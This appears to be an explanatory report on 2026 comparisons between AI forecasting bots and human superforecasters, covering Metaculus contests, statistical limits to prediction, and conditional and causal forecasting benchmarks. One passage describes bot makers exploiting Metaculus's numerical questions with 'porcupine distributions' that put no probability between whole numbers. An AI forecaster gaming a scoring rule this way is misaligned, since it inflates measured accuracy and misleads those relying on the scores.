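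By early December 2026 no results from the new round had appeared, so the July comparison was still the latest one with superforecasters. People were already using it to support stronger claims than the institute had made. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published on 19 November, cited it together with the Metaculus Cup as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The ForecastBench data are consistent with AI forecasters equalling top humans, but don't establish that they beat them.

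## August 2026: is there a limit to how well anyone can forecast?

Once AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters, they could level off or go far past them. In his July essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called this a "great test case" for AI in general. Machines have far surpassed people at chess, Go and protein folding, but those are narrow tasks, and forecasting draws on most of what people mean by judgment. Alexander argued that if AI levels off near the best humans in forecasting, it might also level off in research and persuasion, at least for a while. If it keeps improving, he argued, people should worry that it will do the same in other fields. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer after two.

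### The prediction that people are already near the limit

Alexander was responding to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to level off. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that machines easily beat people at chess because speed matters there, but that speed doesn't matter in most real work. They think that in many other areas people already do about as well as possible, and the remaining errors come from chance. They give forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests as examples, and predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

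Narayanan and Kapoor added "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools", which makes the prediction harder to refute. Good Judgment's complaint that ForecastBench's superforecasters worked largely alone therefore matters more here than it did for the parity claim. Narayanan and Kapoor also admitted that the prediction needed to be more precise, because they hadn't decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If an AI system won only because people were overconfident, a simple formula could correct their forecasts, and the win might not count.

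The passage gives no deadline. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, read it as covering "at least a decade" and bet against it. In December 2025 they gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. AI could meet that standard either by beating superforecasters who worked without AI or by getting a lower Brier score than a respected platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions.

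No result clearly met either test by the deadline. A bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), but one Cup involves too much luck to show a meaningful advantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 forecasting results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in November that they expected AI to keep improving quickly, but saw a "growing chasm" between its performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks where success is easy to verify. Forecasting doesn't fit neatly into either group, because anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but that may take years.

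### What "irreducible error" means

Irreducible error is the second term in the formula for the expected Brier score:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Here q is the true chance and p is the forecast. Suppose q is 70% and p is 60%. The first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.21, so a perfect forecaster would improve the expected score only from 0.22 to 0.21. If the best people are usually within ten points of the true chance, Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and AI can beat them only narrowly.

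But nobody ever observes a true chance, only whether the event happened. A 70% chance is always a chance given some body of information, and more information can change it. Imagine a large set of questions on which the best people all say 70%, and 70% of the events happen. Suppose half of these events really had a 95% chance and half had a 45% chance, and a clue that everyone overlooked would have told them apart. A forecaster who found the clue would have an expected score of

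½ × 0.95 × 0.05 + ½ × 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.148

The "irreducible" 0.21 has fallen by almost a third. The people who said 70% were perfectly calibrated, so no one could have told from their record that they were missing anything.

The dispute is therefore about how much useful evidence the best human forecasters leave unused. When people were asking whether the US would attack Venezuela, part of the answer may have been in ship movements that anyone could track, and part may have depended on a decision the president hadn't yet made. A better forecaster could learn more from the ship movements but could do little more to predict the decision.

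### Football, baseball and films

The most concrete evidence for a nearby limit is older than language models. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models. They used more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Their football model knew only which team was at home and how many of its last 16 games each team had won:

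chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) ÷ 2

If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors had won 6 of theirs, the model gave the home team a 77% chance. The film model used the number of screens a film would open on and how often people had searched for it online. The researchers also included a baseline that used none of this information and made the same forecast for every game, or for every film.

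The table shows the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. For yes-or-no forecasts, this is the square root of the Brier score.

| | Baseline | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (final margin, in points) | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball (whether the home team wins) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films (logarithm of opening-weekend takings) | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

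The markets beat the simple models by about 3% on football and 6% on films, and by almost nothing on baseball. Goel and colleagues concluded that two or three facts contained nearly all the predictive power, and that there might be "rather severe limits to prediction".

One of the researchers brought the study into the 2026 debate. Daniel Reeves (2026), in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, wrote that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, because the systems involved are chaotic. He expected AI to become "slightly superhuman" at forecasting in the next couple of years, though he allowed that all bets might be off for a true superintelligence. (Not everyone thinks next month's weather is out of reach. Ren and Khoja put 70% on AI building deterministic 30-day weather models by 2050.)

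Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting, but he thinks it is an exception and expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things. They see chess as the exception. He compares taking comfort from a plateau in forecasting to taking comfort from AI's failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

If he is right, the July essay's test could refute Narayanan and Kapoor but not confirm their view. An AI that forecast far better than any human team would prove them wrong on an example they chose themselves. If AI forecasting stopped improving, the reason might only be that world events are hard to predict, and the result would be little evidence about AI in research.

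### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered Reeves in August. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Alexander, 2026) gives odds of about 70–30 that AI will far surpass top human forecasters rather than stop at or slightly above their level.

His first argument is that leagues design sport to be unpredictable. Salary caps and player drafts keep the teams even, because nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won. He also thinks that 3% undersells the markets. Knowing the teams' records reduced the error in football by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much again. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.)

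Goel and colleagues had anticipated the first argument. They looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one, which made up 37% of the total, and the markets' errors were still only 2 to 4% smaller than the simple model's. They also included films because nobody designs box office receipts to be uncertain. Alexander replies that the number of screens already separates a small independent film from a Disney blockbuster, so the market had little to add. That's true, but it supports the study's point that a simple model can predict almost as well as a market.

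His stronger argument compares sport with the questions on Metaculus. The best forecasts in the sports data beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while the Pros on Metaculus beat it by 0.13. The Pros have therefore already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports results suggest is possible.

The 0.04 figure applies only to football, and the figure for baseball is about 0.01. Some of the Pros' 0.13 also requires no skill, because most Metaculus questions resolve No. If 67% do, as in the spring 2026 bot contest, a forecaster who always says 33% beats one who always says 50% by 0.03. That still leaves 0.10, so Alexander is right that geopolitical questions are more predictable than football games.

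It doesn't follow that people have left more room for improvement. One of his examples is whether the US will bomb Canada in the next month. Questions like that increase the Pros' lead over a constant 50%, but a better forecaster could gain almost nothing on them. A constant 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, and the Pros' lead brings theirs down to about 0.12. The disagreement is over how much of that 0.12 anyone could remove, which the comparison with sport can't show.

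### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then tried to estimate where the ceiling might be, using Metaculus's scale for AI models. On his rough version of that scale, the best AI forecasters score about 30, the Pros about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. He made three estimates, each by analogy with an earlier advance:

- A ceiling of 56 assumes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study.
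- A ceiling of 65 assumes that AI will beat Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety beats other professionals.
- A ceiling of 85 assumes that top forecasters fall as far short of perfection as top chess players do. By Alexander's account, chess programs can now give a top player a head start worth 2.4 pawns. He rounds this up to three pawns, or about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and treats the gap between Samotsvety and the Pros as the equivalent in forecasting.

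He also worked out what these scores would mean in practice. For events that happened after a market of strong forecasters had priced them at 50%, an AI would have given an average probability of 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on which of the three ceilings it had reached.

Moving from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, but the average hides larger differences. Suppose an AI could sort questions priced at 50% into two equal groups, one with a 64% chance of happening and one with a 36% chance. Of the events that happened, 64% would come from the first group, so its average forecast for them would be

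0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%

A trader who could tell which 50-cent contracts were worth 64 cents and which were worth 36 would get rich. For an average of 62%, the two groups would have to be worth about 74 and 26 cents.

All three ceilings are very uncertain because they depend on Samotsvety's score. The figure of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer told him that 40 was more likely in messier conditions. Alexander doesn't show his arithmetic, but the first two estimates are consistent with a starting score of 50. For the first, reducing the root mean squared error by 6% reduces the Brier score by about 12%, and 12% of the distance from 50 to 100 is 6 points, which gives 56. The second is 50 plus the 15-point gap between Samotsvety and the Pros.

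| Analogy | Ceiling if Samotsvety scores 50 | Ceiling if Samotsvety scores 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Markets and simple models | 56 | 47 |
| Samotsvety and other professionals | 65 | 45 |
| Chess | 85 | 50 to 55 |

(The last entry is a range because the three gaps could be added to either the Pros' score or Samotsvety's.) With the reviewer's figure, every ceiling falls below the lowest of Alexander's three. Even his own 56 is only six points above a team that scores 50, which seems closer to Reeves's "slightly superhuman" than to the outcome Alexander considers 70% likely.

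The conversion into market prices may be wrong in the other direction. On this scale, a score of 85 is about three-quarters of the way from a market of strong forecasters, at perhaps 42, to perfection. But an AI that averages 62% on those events has reduced its expected Brier score by only about a quarter, from 0.25 to 0.19. A reduction of three-quarters would put the average near 87%. Alexander warns readers that he guessed some of the reference points and relied more and more on AI for the "napkin math".

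We also can't tell how large the next improvement will be from the size of the last. In the 2010 study, the simple football model improved on the baseline by 0.8 points, and the market improved on the model by 0.4. For films, the corresponding improvements were 1.21 and 0.04.

The chess analogy is also weak because chess involves no chance or hidden information. A chess player falls short only by failing to calculate, while a forecaster may fall short because nobody has the necessary facts. Narayanan and Kapoor had already named chess as an exception for a different reason, and the analogy gives them no reason to change their minds. Some of Alexander's draft readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well, because a program can play itself millions of times. He answered that he was asking only how far people fall short of the best possible play, not how easily AI could get there, but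 this doesn't address the problem of missing facts.

One of Alexander's footnotes is more relevant than any of the three analogies. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repeat the 2010 study with recent sports bets from Polymarket and Kalshi. It reported almost the same results, even though people now bet far more money on prediction markets. If correct, this would be evidence of a real plateau, at least in sport, but Alexander couldn't follow Claude Code's reasoning and said he couldn't vouch for it.

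### What would count as an answer

Everyone in this argument can accept a near-tie between bots and Pros in 2026. They disagree about what happens next.

The July essay put the best AI systems at about 31 and the Pros at 36. If AI keeps gaining 0.9 points a month, it will reach about 53 by July 2028, 17 points above the Pros' current score. The Pros led the bots by about that much in early 2025, and a single contest was enough to show that the lead was real. Two years should be long enough to see whether AI has pulled well ahead of human teams, as Alexander said. It won't be long enough to test his ceilings, because 53 is below the lowest of them. At that rate, AI wouldn't reach 85 until the middle of 2031.

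A lead of that size over a team of Pros, repeated in several contests, would refute both Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and Reeves's. If the bots' scores stopped improving with newer models while still within a few points of the Pros' scores, that would count against Alexander. A steady lead of three or four points would be the hardest result to interpret, because Reeves could call it "slightly superhuman", Narayanan and Kapoor could say it wasn't meaningful, and it would be hard to detect in a contest with a hundred shared questions.

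The Pros' own use of AI could keep them level with the bots for years, even as both got much better. Narayanan and Kapoor could claim that as a success only if an AI forecaster counts as a "simple automated tool", which seems a stretch. A fairer test would include a group of strong forecasters who agreed not to use AI, as Ren and Khoja's criteria require. If the bots' lead over that group kept growing, it would show that human accuracy in 2026 was not the limit, even if people with AI kept pace.

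## August to December 2026: the results of live contests

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in the summer of 2026, according to an *Economist* article that Hindustan Times republished in September and an AFP report from October. No bot had won before, and when Alexander published his essay, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. Two contests between bots and Metaculus Pros ended almost level. Their results, published in September and December, are much better evidence than the Cup, which got most of the attention.

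### A bot wins the Summer Cup

Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent, reports that Mantic's system won and that the company raised $25 million in September. Anyone can enter the Cup, and most entrants answer only some of the questions, but the article's Russian headline describes the 676 entrants whom Mantic beat as superforecasters.

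Far fewer entrants answer most of the questions. In the spring Cup, 54 answered more than three-quarters of them. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd both overall and among those 54, so everyone ranked above it had also answered more than three-quarters. An entrant's total is the sum of their scores on each question, so a skipped question adds nothing. This gives bots an advantage over people who lose interest partway through.

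Alexander's July essay on Astral Codex Ten had warned that a Cup involves a "heavy dose of luck". De Neufville published the standings for 20 August, when the bot laertes led with 661 points and Mantic's bot was fifth with 533. If Mantic did win, it made up 128 points on laertes in what remained of the contest. A single question can do that. If one forecaster gives the actual outcome 72% for as long as the question is open and another gives it 20%, the difference between their scores is

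100 × ln(0.72 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 128

The spring contest between bots and Pros can be used to estimate roughly how much luck affects scores over a whole Cup. The difference between the two teams' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. Over fifty questions, the standard deviation of the total difference would be 18 × √50, or about 130 points, so two equally good forecasters could easily finish as far apart as first and fifth were on 20 August. The figure is probably higher for individuals, because a team's combined forecasts are steadier.

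Entering more bots also raises the best bot's score through luck, but this is a poor explanation for the bots' success because the effect probably still favoured the humans. On these figures, each forecaster's own luck moves their score by about 90 points over a Cup, up or down. The luckiest of ten equally good bots would finish about 140 points above their true level, and the luckiest of twenty about 170, so doubling the number of bots adds about 30 points to the best score without any of them forecasting better. The luckiest of fifty equally good humans would gain about 200 points. Bots also gain less from numbers because those that run the same few language models tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

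How much should one win change anyone's mind? Imagine someone who was evenly split in June between two views: that bots had a 15% chance of winning each Cup, or that they had a 50% chance. After the win, that person should give the second view

0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.15) ≈ 77%

That is a real change, but the first view could still be right. The result is weaker evidence that AI equals or beats top humans than Alexander suggested when he cited it in November.

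Two features of the Cup also suit bots. Scores depend on the forecast over the whole time a question is open, so it helps to update often, which is easy for a program. Metaculus also shows participants the Community Prediction on its public questions, so bots can learn from the human crowd. Metaculus (2026) lets bots enter the Cup but doesn't pay them prizes.

### Ten bots against ten Pros

The contests with the Pros avoid most of these problems. The first contest of 2026 ran from 7 January to 15 April. Metaculus opened a new question to the bots every two hours and closed it an hour and a half later. Ten Pros also forecast a random sample of these questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period. Metaculus hid each side's forecasts from the other and scored the forecasts that stood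 when the question closed.

After Metaculus discarded one question that was too ambiguous to settle, 99 shared questions remained. Of these, 63 were yes-or-no, 27 were numerical and nine were multiple-choice.

Metaculus picked the bot team by results on the questions the Pros did not answer. Cassi's bot came sixth overall but missed the team because some of its best results were on the questions it shared with the Pros. jonahSingerbot, which came tenth, also missed the team. Laertes and nostreambot took their places.

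The team trailed the Pros by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to +2.37. To turn a head-to-head score into a ratio of probabilities, divide it by 100 and take the exponential:

bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability = e^(score ÷ 100)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred, and the ratio is a geometric average over all the questions. The last column of the table shows what that ratio would mean for an event the Pros had given a 70% chance.

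| Contest | Bots' average score | Bots' probability compared with the Pros' | Bots' forecast if the Pros said 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | −20.03 | 18% less | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% less | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less | 69.8% |

The intervals for spring 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so the improvement is real. The standard deviation of the gap on individual questions also fell from about 42 points to 18, which means that the bots had largely stopped making forecasts wildly different from the Pros'. Some of this convergence may have happened because the Pros were using AI for their research.

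### Why the Pros won 64% of the questions

The Pros gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the bots did on 64% of the shared questions. If the two sides had been equally likely to win each question, a split that lopsided would occur in fewer than one in a hundred contests. This seems to show that the Pros were better.

The bots' wins were often larger than the Pros'. Suppose a bot forecasts 60% and a Pro forecasts 75% on questions where the true chance is 68%. The Pro wins 68% of them, but the bot gains so much on the rest that their average scores are equal. In the real contest, the Pros were probably also more confident than the bots, and slightly too confident on some questions. The average also depends heavily on a few large wins. In 2024 a bot beat the Pros by 124 points on a question about Nvidia only because it had the company's value wrong.

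Results for each type of question were uneven:

| Type of question | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numerical | −23.2 | +3.47 |

Without the numerical questions, the bots would have trailed by nearly 3 points, though Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples. Another reason for caution about the numerical result is that a bot can send Metaculus an exact probability distribution, while a person has to shape one on a screen with a mouse. Some bot makers had exploited this on questions where only whole numbers were possible, by putting no probability between the whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Metaculus converts such questions to another format when it notices the problem, so the effect on the contest was probably small.

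The Pros did better individually than their team's narrow win suggests, with nine of the ten finishing above every bot. The top bot, GreeneiBot2, had an average peer score of 20.5, compared with 25.3 for the best Pro and 18.6 for the lowest-ranked. GreeneiBot2 alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team.

But that ranking used total points, and several bots missed questions. Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 and came 15th, although its average of 23.2 points was higher than that of six of the ten Pros. It may have been lucky in which questions it missed, and the margin of error on its average is 12 points. Still, the finding that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot partly reflects which bots were running every day.

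### The summer contest

The next contest, on questions from May to August, was closer still. Wilson reported on 1 December that the bot team had trailed by 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value (one that counts a gap in either direction) of 0.935. Metaculus's p-value for spring, 0.247, was one-sided, and the two-sided equivalent would be about 0.49.

The summer results alone can't exclude a Pro lead of 5 or 6 points, so the smaller gap isn't stronger evidence of equality than the spring result. A p-value of 0.935 means the gap of 0.26 points is about 0.08 standard errors, so the standard error is about 3.2 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly −6.6 to +6.1, which is much wider than the interval for spring.

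The average of the two contests, weighted toward the more precise one, is about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to +2.1. The interval narrowly excludes a deficit of 5 points, which is how far a bot that says 60% trails a Pro who correctly says 75%.

Only four of the ten Pros beat every bot this time, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine. One likely reason is that the bots improved. Another is that the number of bots rose from 173 to 274, so more of them could get lucky. The comparison between teams, which doesn't have this problem, shows no detectable change since spring (p = 0.784).

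The typical bot is still far behind the Pros. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, meaning it gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros did. The near-tie applies only to the ten bots that did best on other questions. Buyers shouldn't assume that a company with no record in these contests has a bot as good as those ten.

### How many questions would settle it

If the Pros really are better by 1.25 points, how long would it take to show it? The margin of error in spring was 3.62 points, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For it to fall to 1.25, the number of questions n must satisfy

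3.62 × √(99 ÷ n) = 1.25

n = 99 × (3.62 ÷ 1.25)² ≈ 830

That is more than eight contests of the same size, or nearly three years of contests at three a year. Even then, a real lead of 1.25 points would be statistically significant only about half the time, because luck would otherwise push the measured gap below the threshold. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,700 questions.

The first calculation gives about 19,000 questions for a gap of 0.26 points. Nobody is going to run a contest that large, and there would be little reason to, because the difference between 69.8% and 70% hardly ever affects a decision.

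Pooling results over several years wouldn't help much either, because by the time the Pros had answered 830 questions, most of the data would be about bots that nobody used any more. The contests can show when one side is well ahead, as they did in 2025, but not which side is ahead when the two are this close.

### The July debate used old results

The bots made their last forecasts in the spring contest eleven weeks before Alexander's essay appeared. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the outcome on 2 September, two months after the essay and twenty weeks after the contest closed. Part of the delay was unavoidable because some questions didn't resolve until May.

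Everyone arguing in July therefore relied on older numbers. The newest published comparison between bots and Pros was from spring 2025, when the bots lost by 20 points. Metaculus' research summary, *FutureEval* (2026), drew on the four older contests and described the Pros' lead as large in every season. Good Judgment repeated that description in July. Alexander's figure for the value of a scaffold came from autumn 2025.

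The Pros have still won all six contests. People had quoted the year-old result accurately, but it was a bad guide because the gap between the Pros and the bots had since shrunk by more than nine-tenths. The December figures may also be out of date, because they describe the bots that were running in the summer.

### A superforecaster changes his mind

In 2025 the superforecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the leading language models were no match for top human forecasters on social and political questions. On 22 August 2026 he wrote that the models were now close. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but he explains his reasoning in enough detail for readers to judge it independently of that interest.

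One argument is that he used to doubt whether language models could produce new insights near the limits of human knowledge, and they have since solved important open problems in mathematics. This is the weaker argument, because a mathematician can check a proof but no one can check a forecast until the event happens. Nate Silver had already argued that success at mathematics needn't carry over to forecasting.

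His other reason concerns judgment, the hard-to-explain sense of how things tend to go. He had thought it was the core of forecasting, but he now suspects that people rely on it largely because the full analysis would take too long. An AI system doesn't need this shortcut because, he estimates, it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic in documents from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

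In these examples, the agent's advantage came from finding facts that most human entrants would have missed, rather than from weighing facts better. This fits the Metaculus contests, where bots used to lose many points by getting basic facts wrong. It would also explain why the bots caught up so fast, since better research tools can fix such errors quickly.

De Neufville writes that AI agents still can't open some web pages that people can read. He thinks this should be easy to fix and shows that AI has room to improve. Agents also misapply probability at times, trust their own reasoning too much and overlook connections that others would make. He thinks human forecasters share these failings.

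Good Judgment, which has the opposite commercial interest, reported in July that it hadn't found language models to be as good as its Superforecasters in its work for clients. It acknowledged that the sample was small, and it published no scores. The 99 shared questions are much stronger evidence than either side's experience.

### Political scientists, a crowd and three AI systems

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor the state of US democracy, began a different kind of comparison in the summer. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities for American political events from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems, made by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The experts know the subject but needn't have a forecasting record, so this is closer to Tetlock's original study of specialists than to a contest with Pros.

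The AI systems' reasoning is public, and readers can filter the questions by whether they have resolved, including those that Metaculus later annulled. Bright Line Watch also gives two versions of the experts' yes-or-no forecasts, the plain median and one corrected for pessimism. Once enough questions have resolved, readers should be able to see whether the correction helped.

Bright Line Watch's record so far contains forecasts but no accuracy scores. Bright Line Watch last checked which questions had resolved on 19 August, only weeks after most of the forecasts were made. The experts also answered only six of the main questions, which is too few to rank anyone.

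The eventual scores will be hard to compare because the forecasts were made at different times. Mantic's forecasts are from 16 June, FutureSearch's from 7 to 27 July, and Preseen's from 8 and 21 July. The experts had until 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, eight weeks after Mantic's.

An eight-week gap between forecasts can affect scores even if nothing happens in that time. Suppose Mantic gave an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year, with the risk spread evenly over the period. If the event hadn't happened by 11 August, the same reasoning would give about 7%. A Metaculus crowd that agreed completely with Mantic would then get a better score just because it answered later. A fair ranking would need forecasts from the same day, or at least an adjustment for the elapsed time.

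### The Fall Cup

The next Metaculus Cup started on 28 August and runs until 1 January 2027, so it had no winner by early December. Metaculus (2026) is offering $5,000 in prizes, and the pool grows by $2,500 if the Community Prediction beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. The Community Prediction has an advantage because it is a median of many forecasts.

In the contest between people and bots, a second bot win would be more informative than the first. It would move someone who was evenly split in June, and at 77% after the summer, to about 92%. A human win would lower that person's estimate only to 66%, because bots with an even chance of winning would still lose half the time.

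In November, Alexander also predicted that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which he put about six months behind the specialised systems, would match top humans by the end of the year. His dates are consistent if the best bots matched the Pros in April, since six months later is October. But it took a team of ten bots to match them, and Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold gave a lead of six months to a year. In May, Metaculus had extrapolated that models with only a simple prompt would catch up around June 2027.

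The spring results support the later date, because for the first time none of Metaculus's simple bots ranked among the top ten bots, though these ran older models than their rivals. If Metaculus tests current models with the same prompt in autumn and takes as long to publish as it did for the last two contests, it will publish the answer between March and May 2027.

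## Autumn 2026: what the forecasts are for and which questions remain untested

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November, Alexander treated the contest between AI and human forecasters as over on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. By then, superforecasters and the best AI system were almost tied on ForecastBench, at 68.9 and 68.8, according to Harford's column. Alexander wanted to know how much worse AI systems get on the kinds of question that the benchmarks leave out, which are often the ones people most need answered.

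### If A happens, how likely is B?

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. "Will the stock market crash?" is an ordinary question, and "If the Democrats win the next election, will the stock market crash?" is a conditional one. In symbols:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A)

If the Democrats have a 50% chance of winning, and there is a 5% chance that they win and the market crashes, the conditional forecast of a crash given a Democratic win is 10%.

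About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander heard this from people at the institute and gives no scores. The systems apparently didn't quite understand what conditional questions meant. His sources expected the systems to improve gradually and thought they were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. The sources wouldn't guess whether AI was better or worse at them than the average smart person. The institute is preparing a new test, and Alexander expected results within a few months.

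These tests need many questions, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, a researcher needs about 1,000 questions to get 100 scores. Prediction markets have the same problem and must refund traders when the condition fails, which is one reason they offer few conditional questions.

### What would A cause?

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who has a decision to make. Suppose a forecaster believes these invented probabilities:

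| | Economy good in 2027 | Economy bad in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats win in 2026 | 25% | 25% |
| Republicans win in 2026 | 35% | 15% |

The chance of a bad economy is 25 ÷ 50 = 50% if the Democrats win and 15 ÷ 50 = 30% if the Republicans win. As Alexander points out, this could be because a bad economy under a Republican president helps the Democrats win and then continues, not because a Democratic win would harm the economy. The next table splits the same probabilities by the state of the economy before the election.

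| Economy before the election | Winner | Good in 2027 | Bad in 2027 | Chance of a bad economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Democrats | 16% | 24% | 60% |
| Weak | Republicans | 3% | 7% | 70% |
| Strong | Democrats | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Strong | Republicans | 32% | 8% | 20% |

Whether the economy starts weak or strong, a Democratic win now lowers the chance of a bad economy by 10 points. The first table suggested the opposite because the Democrats mostly win when the economy is already weak. To estimate the effect of the result itself, the forecaster should give a weak and a strong start their overall probabilities, here 50% each, regardless of who wins:

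if the Democrats win: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

if the Republicans win: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

The forecaster can add more variables in the same way, such as whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel, but an AI system could forecast them all at added expense. Alexander suggests that with enough relevant variables, a set of conditional forecasts becomes a causal one.

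It is hard to include enough variables. If the forecaster leaves out something that affects both the election and the economy, the answer will still be wrong, and the error won't be visible in the numbers. Holding some variables constant also makes the answer worse. For example, holding constant a tax law that the winners passed after the election would hide part of their effect on the economy.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports Claude Opus 5's forecasts about a possible US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems. The model put the chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage at 62% if Congress passed the law and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing and predicted that it would probably pass only after some great shock, which might itself involve such a disaster. This is a sensible conditional forecast, but a policymaker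 could easily take this to mean that a pause causes disasters.

FutureSearch sells a feature meant to avoid this. It tells its AI system to imagine advising the person about to decide, instead of adding variables. The system forecasts the outcome of each option, including how other people would react. According to the company, this works only when one person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Giving a grant meets these conditions, but passing a law usually doesn't, and the company says it hasn't solved its own example about the pause. It also says the method appears to work as well as a great human forecaster, but it gives no accuracy scores for causal forecasts.

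### Replaying a computer game

Nobody can rerun an election with a different winner to check a causal forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), computer players play the first 60 turns of a game, and the forecaster gets a report of about 300 lines, with maps. One question is whether the Komi civilization, which has about 19 cities at that point, will have more than 25 by turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game and either add 500 gold to a civilization's treasury or change its government to a republic. The computer players then finish the altered game. The AI models forecast its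 outcome twice, with and without being told about the change.

In a pilot, all nine models forecast the altered games better on average when they were told about the change. The gains were between 0.013 and 0.062, depending on the model and the change.

A further check makes this evidence less convincing. When the researchers added a condition with no content to the question, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165. When they told it about the change to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360, well above the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But the model forecast much worse after learning a relevant fact, so the result doesn't show that it understands the fact's effects, and they don't explain how this fits with the gains.

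Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations. The questions they have released don't yet include ordinary conditional ones, so they can't be used for the comparison Alexander wants between plain, conditional and causal forecasts. The researchers also compare each forecast with a single continuation of the game, whose outcome depends partly on luck. They propose playing each game many times from the same position, which can't be done with a real election. If the Komi passed 25 cities in 70 of 100 games, the researchers would know that the true chance was close to 70%.

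It is unclear how far success at Freeciv would carry over to politics. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but thinks the gap between plain and causal forecasts might be similar in both. That is a reasonable first guess, but there is little evidence for it so far. Models that did well on the game's yes-or-no questions tended to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions too, but the correlation was only 0.43. The game's computer players also follow fixed rules instead of adapting as politicians do. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which describes another set of Freeciv forecasting tests, warns that good results don't validate policy recommendations for human societies.

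### Growth that suddenly stops

Planners often need a range of likely values rather than a yes-or-no forecast. Hospital managers preparing for an epidemic, for example, need to know how many patients to expect. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models can be worse at forecasting such ranges when a quantity is growing faster and faster and its growth may suddenly stop.

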